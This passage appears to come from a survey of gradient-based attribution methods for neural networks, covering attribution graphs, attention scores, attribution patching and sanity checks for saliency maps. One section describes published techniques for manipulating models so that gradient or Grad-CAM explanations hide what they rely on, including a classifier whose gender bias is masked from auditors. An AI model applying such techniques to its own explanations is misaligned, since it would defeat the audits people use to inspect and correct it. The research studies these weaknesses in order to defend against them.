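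Ameisen and colleagues instead measure a feature's influence through such paths as a share. They take the absolute values of the connections into each target and rescale them to add up to 1. If the output gets 40% of its input from s and 60% from t, and t gets half of its input from s, the influence of s is 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7. They use these shares to prune a graph to about a tenth of its nodes. The shares have no sign, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the logit.

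One graph shows how the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for producing each word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and these promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph treats as fixed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that makes such graphs for popular models with public weights.

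### What the frozen parts hide

For some prompts, the computation of interest happens in attention. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model picked that word to copy. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made the graph "essentially useless". An ordinary gradient does pass through the attention weights, but it can be close to zero when attention is saturated.

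The graphs also leave out inactive features, which matter when the model's answer depends on suppressing them. In Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them unless someone adds them. The researchers also couldn't trace why the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms.

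Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap in attention. Before the softmax, an attention score multiplies the vector of the token that attends by the vector of the token it attends to, with a matrix W in between. Writing both vectors as sums of features divides the score into pairs:

attention score = Σi Σj fi·hj·(vi · W·vj) + terms with constants and errors

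Here fi is the activation of a feature at the attending token, and hj is the activation of a feature at the other token. For the second "Aunt", the important attention heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in these heads' attention calculation, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

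Each term depends on a pair of features, and removing either feature removes the whole term, so there is no unique way to divide it between them. The terms also explain the score before the softmax. The softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a token can receive less attention just because another token's score rose.

The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder at every layer and calculate gradient scores only between neighbouring layers. These scores have to pass through the original feed-forward networks, so they are no longer linear. The researchers gave up this linearity, the main advantage of the transcoder, to see which attention heads carry each effect.

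### When a small change switches features on or off

Thresholds cause another problem for graphs that connect sparse autoencoder features. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features, and Li defines a feature's margin as how far its encoder score must move before the feature enters or leaves this selection. If many features have small margins, a slight change in the model's state can switch some of them on and others off.

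For example, suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and four candidates have scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. Removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.1. The scores are now 5, 2.8, 3 and 1, so the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 3, although no score moved by more than 0.2. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second activation falls only to 2.8 and the third stays at 0.

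Li describes a graph as "decided at the margin" when the features that cross the cutoff account for most of the change. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders from neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. With ReLU, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU feature's activation rises continuously from zero. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which jumps at its threshold, so their graphs might have a similar problem.

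Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the encoder scores, then reapplies the selection rule. In the example, it predicts all four activations correctly. On one pair of autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, it reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

But the margin graph predicted the model's output less accurately than the standard graph, even though it predicted the features better. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

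The reconstruction error explains this result. The model has no cutoff, so its internal state changes only slightly when one feature replaces another. The decoded activations jump, and the reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction, offsetting the jump. Li's test held the error at its old value, so the jump remained. Much of the switching therefore comes from the autoencoder's selection rule, and a graph that treats the error as constant can't represent the compensation.

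The margin matters most for claims that one feature activates another. The score fi · (vi · g) for the model's output doesn't use the next layer's autoencoder, so the autoencoder's cutoff can't affect it. Running the layer again may be the simplest way to find out which features switch on or off. Li timed 48 interventions at one token, each of which removed or weakened a feature. On a fast graphics processor, exact recalculation took 2.93 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3.

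### Choosing features to detect or to change

A gradient score is the product of a feature's activation fi, which shows whether the feature is present in the text, and the derivative vi · g, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in that activation. In the example with three features, "praise" is the most active, but "complaint" has the largest derivative in magnitude. Turning up "complaint" is therefore the first thing to try for lowering the logit for "great", even though its activation and gradient score are both zero. The full score is more useful for choosing which feature to turn off, because an inactive feature can't be turned off.

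Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested a related distinction on ten language models and 15 tasks. They built one direction for each concept from pairs of possible next words, such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence, rather than starting from a list of features. One method averages the difference between the model's internal states after each word. Another averages the difference between the gradients of the prediction loss for the two words, with respect to either the internal state or the model's weights.

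To test detection, the researchers measured how well each direction separated texts with the concept from other texts. To test intervention, they added the direction to the internal state or the weights and measured the change in the probability of the target word. Internal states gave the best detection, and gradients with respect to the weights gave the strongest interventions. Gradients with respect to the internal state were about twice as effective for intervention as the states themselves, but this advantage largely disappeared when they used all layers together instead of selecting the best one.

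Timing may explain part of the difference. The internal states for "she" and "he" are identical until the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model produces the word. A gradient can be computed at that earlier point because the candidate word enters through the loss. To test this explanation, the researchers chose sparse autoencoder features from states before the target word. This raised the average change in probability from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the results for gradients.

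Interventions on sparse autoencoder features were the weakest of all the methods, but Drechsel and Herbold had chosen each feature by how well its activation identified the concept. Arad and colleagues had already found that features that respond strongly to a concept often have little useful effect on the output. The result is therefore a reason not to choose features for intervention by their activations, but it doesn't show that choosing them by vi · g would work as badly. Drechsel and Herbold also measured the interventions only at the target word, so a direction that raises the probability of "she" might still make the rest of the text worse.

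## How well do gradient scores predict the results of interventions?

Gradients taken from the language model itself usually predict whether an intervention on a feature will raise or lower the output, and for small changes they also predict by how much. They can fail badly for large changes, such as replacing the output of a whole layer. Gradients taken from a separate classifier trained on the model's features are much less reliable, because the classifier may use features that the model ignores.

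### Size and direction

To test gradient scores, researchers change each feature inside the model, measure the change in the output, and correlate these changes with the scores. They often use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Comparing absolute values shows whether the scores predict the size of an effect, while comparing signed values also takes its direction into account.

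A score can do well on size and badly on direction. The variant of the toy network in which "good food" has a value of 3 is an example:

| Phrase | Gradient score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0 | 0 |
| good food | 3 | −1.5 |
| slow service | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the signs, the two columns have the same order, so the correlation is 1. With the signs, it is −0.5, because "good food" has the highest score and the lowest effect. The phrase with the highest score is the most influential, but removing it to make the review look less negative would make it look more negative.

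Inactive features can inflate these correlations. With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature's score and removal effect are both zero, so they always match. For example, suppose four of eight features are inactive, and the active ones have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The score ranks the active features in reverse order, but the Spearman correlation over all eight is still 0.73. This correlation reflects only the difference between active and inactive features, which is already clear from the activations.

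### A test on sentiment features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested scores for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and took the model's internal state at layer 7 as input. The texts were movie-review sentences from SST-2.

GPT-2 predicts words rather than sentiment, so the researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token. One probe was linear. The other had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and used only 116 features, each of which was active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. The linear probe classified about 76% of sentences correctly, and the nonlinear probe about 74%.

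They scored the features with gradient times activation, integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over the possible orders of adding features. The baseline came from 100 training sentences, and they averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 other sentences. They then turned up each of the 116 features inside GPT-2, by an amount proportional to its usual activation, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". These are the correlations when they changed the features only at the last token:

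| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weight alone | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient times activation | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods give identical scores for the linear probe because its gradient is constant. After correction for the number of tests, SHAP and integrated gradients significantly predicted the size of an intervention's effect with both probes, while gradient times activation did so only with the linear probe. None of the three methods significantly predicted the effect's direction, but the linear probe's weights did.

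With the nonlinear probe, the methods agreed much more with one another than with the interventions. The correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times activation, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times activation. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods identify the features the model uses. This warning is sound because all three methods analyse the same probe, so its errors can affect all of them.

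### Why the averages lost the direction

The poor results for direction have a simpler explanation than a failure of gradients. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

average score of k = wk · (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in the 100 training sentences)

Both groups are random samples of the same data, so the difference in brackets is positive or negative by chance. Multiplying a weight by this difference destroys the weight's information about direction. This fits the results, in which the weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with direction and the average scores had a correlation of about zero. SHAP has the same problem with the nonlinear probe. Swapping a sentence and its reference reverses the sign of every score, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel over many random pairs.

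The correlations with size may also be partly artificial. The chance differences tend to be larger for features with larger activations, and the researchers increased those features by more. They checked whether equal increases changed the results, but they tested only 20 features, which is too few to tell.

The scores also didn't match the intervention. Turning a feature up by a fixed amount should change the output by roughly that amount times the derivative, whether or not the feature is active. For example, a feature with a derivative of 2, a value of 0 and a baseline of 0.2 has a score of (0 − 0.2)·2 = −0.4, but turning it up raises the probe's output.

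Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a second experiment without the averaging. For each of 100 sentences, they set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with that sentence's SHAP scores. They chose up to 40 features per sentence: the 20 with the largest scores in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores.

| Probe | Score | Size, all chosen features | Size, active features only | Direction, active features only |
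|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | This sentence | 0.414 | 0.202 | 0.144 |
| Linear | Average | −0.269 | 0.285 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear | This sentence | 0.345 | 0.077 | 0.094 |
| Nonlinear | Average | −0.223 | 0.371 | −0.438 |

The sentence's own scores seemed far better than average scores at predicting the size of the effect, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded inactive features from the comparison. Many features with a high average score are inactive in any given sentence, so removing them has no effect. The sentence's own scores remained better at predicting the direction of the effect, although the correlations were low.

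In a third experiment, the researchers made known changes to sentences, either adding a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether features whose activation had changed got higher scores than other, randomly chosen features. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

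The deletions did affect GPT-2's output. The difference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of them, compared with 70% of the insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that features the deleted word had activated may be inactive in the shortened sentence, so their scores are close to zero if their baselines are small. Attribution patching between the two versions of the sentence would be better suited to finding these features, because it multiplies the gradient by the change in activation.

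### The probe and the model can use different features

The scores in these experiments measure how features contribute to the probes' outputs, but the effects of interventions are measured on GPT-2's logits. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the scores identify features that matter to the language model. It can't show whether gradients approximate interventions well. For the linear probe, moving a feature to its baseline changes the output by exactly the feature's score. The low correlations must therefore come from the difference between probe and model, or from the averaging, the baseline or the choice of intervention. Testing the gradient itself would require changing the features and measuring the probe's output.

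Guo and colleagues measured how far gradient scores can differ from the results of interventions. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capital cities and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log probability of the correct answer. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. For each feature, they compared the effect of an intervention with two predictions, one from the model's gradient and one from a linear probe that related the feature's strength at the last token to the output.

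The first experiment moved the model's state slightly along 380 feature directions, chosen for their large probe coefficients. The gradient predicted the correct sign every time, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. The probe's predictions were typically 130 to 400 times too large and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. The gradient's success was almost guaranteed because the changes were tiny, typically altering the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

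Removing features was a harder test. The gradient predicted the correct sign in over 90% of the cases where removal had any effect, and the probe in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features selected for a task had an effect according to the gradient but almost none according to the probe.

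Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

probe's prediction − gradient's prediction = slope term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The slope term arises because the probe fits one line across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt, and the two slopes can differ if the output curves. The omitted-variable term arises because features vary together in natural text, whereas an intervention may change only one. Suppose two channels always have the same value and the output equals the second. A probe fitted only to the first gives it a weight of 1, but changing the first channel alone doesn't change the output, so its gradient is correctly zero. This term also covers changes at tokens outside the probe's input. The covariance term matters for removals because the size of the change varies from prompt to prompt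 and may be related to the model's sensitivity. In the steering tests, the first two terms were each about as large as the probe's coefficient.

The difference affects which features a researcher would choose. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the top feature in a ranking based on activations and outputs barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely, although the researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results. In every combination of model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

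### Interventions on a reconstructed state

Interventions on autoencoder features also differ in how they treat the reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues keep the error and change only the chosen feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed replace the model's state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, once with the feature changed and once without. Subtracting one result from the other removes the direct effect of the reconstruction, but the feature's effect is still measured in a model that runs on reconstructed states. If that model behaves differently from the original, even a perfect gradient of the original could fail to predict the measured effect.

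In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tested how much of a model's behaviour survives such a replacement. They replaced the state of Llama-3-8B at one layer at a time and compared the model's predictions before and after. The original model's average loss was 5.29 bits per token.

| Layer | Same most likely next token | Loss with reconstruction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
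| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 |

Reconstructions at late layers were more accurate to begin with, and the following layers amplified their errors less. At layers 4 and 8, the error grew sharply within one or two layers. Some of the damage may come from the test itself, because the researchers kept only the largest feature activations at each token, a rule the autoencoders didn't necessarily use in training.

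Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use such measurements to compute a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text. The limit is the sum of the loss with reconstructed states, the average difference from the original loss, a penalty for new text that needs features absent from an earlier sample, and allowances for sampling error. They count the certificate as informative if the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. Layers 20 to 30 could meet this threshold, but layers 4 to 16 could not with any amount of data. The threshold is lenient. Layer 20 passed even though the model's most likely token with that layer's reconstructed states matched the original's only 36% of the time. The certificate applies to whole reconstructions, so it doesn't show whether a particular feature's score is right.

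In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less, and reconstruction raised the loss only from 7.19 to 7.39 bits in the main test. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a different autoencoder, but the small increase suggests that reconstruction error is probably not the main reason for their low correlations.

### Attribution patching and exact replacement

Attribution patching uses the model's own gradient, so comparing it with activation patching tests the approximation directly. Many of these comparisons use a task about names, where the model must complete a sentence such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna".

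Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimated and exact effects on 100 pairs of such sentences, using Pearson's correlation, which compares the values rather than their ranks. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method, RelP. Across eight models, RelP's advantage was greatest for these outputs and for the tokens' full vectors.

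Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern with a different measure. The median error of attribution patching was 4% to 7% of the true effect for attention heads, but 42% to 45% for the tokens' full vectors and 46% for feed-forward outputs in one model. Replacing a full vector is a large change that affects everything in the later layers. Changes to single sparse autoencoder features are much smaller, and the estimates for them were nearly perfect. The researchers left out every feature without a measurable effect, so inactive features can't have inflated that result.

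They also tested whether better approximations reduce the error for attention heads. One was integrated gradients with ten steps between a head's original and replacement values. Another, a second-order correction, uses the curvature of the output as well as its slope, here in five steps. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

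| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 |

Integrated gradients and the second-order correction both removed most of the error on the names task. The results for facts are puzzling because integrated gradients changes one head at a time here, so with enough steps it should give the exact effect. Ten steps could miss an abrupt change in the slope, but the second-order correction would probably be off by a different amount, and the two methods' errors are within half a point of each other. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from another difference between the estimates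 and the exact runs. If so, the largest errors in this study make gradients look less accurate than they are.

A smaller error doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Zhang and Wang also calculated Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true effects, averaged over prompts. It was 0.72 for facts in Gemma-2-2B, where the error on the top heads was 52%, but 0.35 for names in Pythia-410M, where the error was 22%. Even a generally good ranking can misplace an important component. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect of 144 heads, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it estimated its effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765.

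The work needed to reach a given accuracy can vary greatly between tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested neurons in Gemma-2-9B exactly, starting with those that had the largest estimated effects, until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 neurons per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for names and 5,664 for facts.

### Predicting what a group of components does

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) instead keeps only a method's highest-ranked connections between model components and measures how well the reduced model performs. A method can therefore do well by finding a good group of connections, even if it estimates their separate effects inaccurately.

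The benchmark has two main measures. Recovery selects connections by their signed scores and averages the reduced models' performance as a fraction of the full model's. Deviation selects connections by absolute score and penalises any difference from the full model, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang obtained these results on the names task:

| Model | Measure | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Second-order correction |
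|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Recovery | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| GPT-2 | Deviation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Recovery | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Deviation | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Recovery | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deviation | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

The better approximations usually found better groups, but in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients was best on recovery and plain attribution patching was best on deviation. A recovery above 1 means the reduced models outperformed the full one on average. This can happen when a method keeps the connections that help the correct answer and drops those that hurt it. Such a group is useful for improving performance, but it does not faithfully reproduce what the model does.

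Methods designed for groups of components can do poorly on single ones. GIM, which changes how the gradient passes through attention, is designed to find important connections. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single heads, it did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They left out RelP and AtP* (Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching) because those methods score different units, so no single table ranks all the methods.

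### Changes that alter the agreement

Attribution patching can give good estimates in one model and poor ones in another of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact replacement in models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the rank correlation 0.972. For π0.5, attribution patching failed to capture the size of the effects. For some input changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. Estimates therefore don't always improve with depth, even though later layers leave less of the network for the gradient to approximate.

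The error also depends on the value that replaces the activation. In GPT-2, the median error for attention heads on the names task was 13.2% when Zhang and Wang replaced activations with zero and 4.9% when they used values from other prompts. In Pythia-410M, replacing with zero gave the lower error, 9.4% compared with 13.3%.

There is also no reason to expect a score for one token to predict the effect of changing every token. When Xie and Al-Moubayed turned features up throughout the sentence instead of only at the last token, the correlation between score and effect size for the nonlinear probe fell from 0.278 to 0.152 for integrated gradients and from 0.279 to 0.210 for SHAP. For gradient times activation, it barely changed, from 0.197 to 0.195.

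Other components may compensate for a change. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to a logit, and a later head adds 1.5 only if the first head's contribution falls below 1. The later head doesn't respond to a small change, so the first head's gradient score is 2. Removing the first head makes the later one add 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5.

Compensation doesn't always cause a mismatch. If the later head instead added 0.75 for every unit the first head lost, the gradient would include this response. The derivative would be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 per unit, so the gradient score would be 0.5, and removing the first head would again lower the logit by 0.5. The estimate fails only when the compensation is uneven, for example when it starts at a threshold. Researchers can check whether the later head is compensating by removing the first head while holding the later one at its original output. If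 the effect rises from 0.5 to 2, the later head accounts for the difference.

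## Can a correctly computed gradient score still mislead?

A correctly computed gradient score can still mislead. The gradient depends on how the output would respond to small changes in the features, including changes that no real text would produce. Training does little to control how the output responds to those unrealistic changes, and a developer can deliberately alter that response. People can also take a score to measure something it doesn't, and the scores depend on which numbers someone chooses to treat as features.

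### Same outputs, different gradients

Suppose a feature v is always either 0 or 2, depending on whether a review contains a certain phrase. One head outputs v and another outputs 3v − v². Both give 0 when v is 0 and 2 when v is 2, so their outputs match on every review. But at v = 2 the first head's derivative is 1 and the second's is 3 − 2·2 = −1, so gradient times activation is 2 for the first and −2 for the second.

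Both gradients are correct. If v rose to 2.1, the first head's output would rise to 2.1 and the second's would fall to 1.89. But v is never 2.1. The removal effect, which is 2 for both heads, is measured by setting v to 0, a value it does take.

This can happen more easily when there are more features. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, consider data with D input numbers that vary in only d independent directions. They prove that for any classifier, there is another that agrees with it on all such data but whose gradients match almost any chosen pattern. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from that pattern is at most d/D, which is small when d is much smaller than D. The result also covers gradient times input and one version of LRP.

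In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants as 0.9·gender + 0.1·income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For a man with an income of 1, the gradient scores are 0.9, 400.1 and −400. Gender now looks negligible, although it still contributes 0.9 of the total score of 1.

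Adding the scores of income and taxes, which always move together, gives 0.1 and exposes the trick. Anders and colleagues propose a more general remedy, keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. For both versions of the loan model, this gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. The remedy requires a good estimate of those directions, which is harder to get for a language model's features than for three columns of a table.

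Explanations can also be unstable without any bad intent. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no importance ranking can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. If two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many trained models makes the results stable, but interchangeable features then tie. Each ranking may be right about its own network, but the instability is a reason not to treat any one ranking as a fact about the data.

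### Changing the explanation on purpose

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that a developer could alter Grad-CAM's maps with little effect on a classifier's accuracy. They continued training three ImageNet networks with an extra objective that favoured a chosen kind of wrong map, such as one that highlights the border of every picture. When they targeted Grad-CAM with uninformative maps, they succeeded on 67% to 99.9% of 10,000 test images, by their own thresholds. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2 percentage points.

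Producing a specific false explanation was harder. Attempts to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both worked for 76% of the elephant maps and 88% of the fire truck maps in one network, but for only 4% and 0% in another.

Heo and colleagues tested whether one of the networks had started to use different pixels, which could have explained why its map changed. They disturbed the pixels in order of their importance in each map. The original map's top pixels mattered almost equally to the original and altered networks, while the altered map's top pixels mattered less than random ones. The altered network was therefore still using much the same evidence, and its new map was wrong.

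Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, went further by changing the architecture as well as the weights. They could produce any Grad-CAM map they wanted while leaving the model's accuracy essentially unchanged. In one version, the map was misleading only when the picture contained a particular pattern, so an auditor who tested ordinary pictures would have seen nothing wrong.

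For text, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, combined a BERT classifier with a small second network. The second network's predictions were nearly uniform, so it hardly affected the decision, but it had large gradients at stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of sentiment sentences. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the highest-scoring word was a stop word:

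| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, combined | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 13.9 | 97.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 5.1 | 79.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Question answering | 12.1 | 40.8 | 7.9 | 13.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 2.9 | 87.9 | 2.9 | 6.7 |

In the last task, the classifier relied on gender. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average word in the original model but 56% below it in the combined model. An auditor who looked only at gradients would probably have missed the bias.

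Integrated gradients held up well because the second network's output is almost constant. That network's slopes can be steep at one point, but its scores along a path must add up to almost nothing. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked a stop word first in 46.7% of the sentiment sentences, though in only 6.2% of the inference examples. Heo and colleagues also found it much harder to fool a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Their attempt reduced the model's accuracy, measured by whether the right class was among its top five guesses, by about 10%.

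Wang and colleagues scored input words, but the effect on hidden features should be different. The two networks run side by side and only their outputs are added, so the derivative of a logit with respect to one of the original network's features stays the same. However, units from the second network could take the top places in a ranking of all hidden features.

Logits have a further weakness that doesn't depend on unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same input-dependent quantity to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily while leaving the probabilities unchanged. In the toy network, subtracting 3·v3 from both logits would change the score of "slow service" for "negative" from 0.5 to −1 without changing any prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax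 Scores* (2023) uses such a shift to produce wrong Grad-CAM maps from logits, while the maps from probabilities don't change. Using the difference between two logits also solves this problem.

### Passing the randomisation check

Before these demonstrations, Grad-CAM had passed two well-known tests from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is removed. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

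Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For gradient times input, the signed map's correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline of the object was still visible in the absolute values, though, because the input is one of the two factors. The same would happen with hidden features. If one feature has a value of 10 and another 0.1, the first will usually have the larger absolute score whatever the head computes. A ranking by absolute score can therefore look stable under randomization mainly because the activations are the same.

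Failing the check is a good reason to doubt that a method depends on the trained weights. But a method can pass and still give wrong scores, because passing shows only that the scores depend on the model. If every gradient score were multiplied by −1, the method would pass just as easily and get every direction wrong. Grad-CAM passed, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights parts of a picture that the network ignores.

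Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random noise gets nearly the best possible result on a common version of the randomisation check, because two noisy maps have little in common. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradient methods on the check but better when they covered parts of the picture and measured the change in the prediction. They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after the upper layers are randomised, because any part of the input that the lower layers ignore remains irrelevant. Many networks also copy a layer's input past the layer, as transformers do throughout, so randomising the layer leaves much of the signal intact.

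The outcome also varies with the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified check on specially designed images, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that conclusions from images don't directly transfer to text. The check is still used, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed it for the more modest purpose of ruling out methods for particular tasks.

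### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone can learn about a model's behaviour near an input from its attribution scores alone. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
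- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions, and reasonably large ReLU networks meet the third.

Suppose a user has to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. For each behaviour, the theorem considers the user's success rate on the model with that behaviour where the user does worst. These two rates can't add up to more than 1, the total from tossing a coin.

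Three small heads with one feature show why. The feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0, so completeness forces the score to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0:

| Head | Complete score | Derivative at 1 | Change in output if v rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 3v − 4·ReLU(v − 0.5) | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| −5v + 6·ReLU(v − 0.5) | −2 | 1 | +0.2 |

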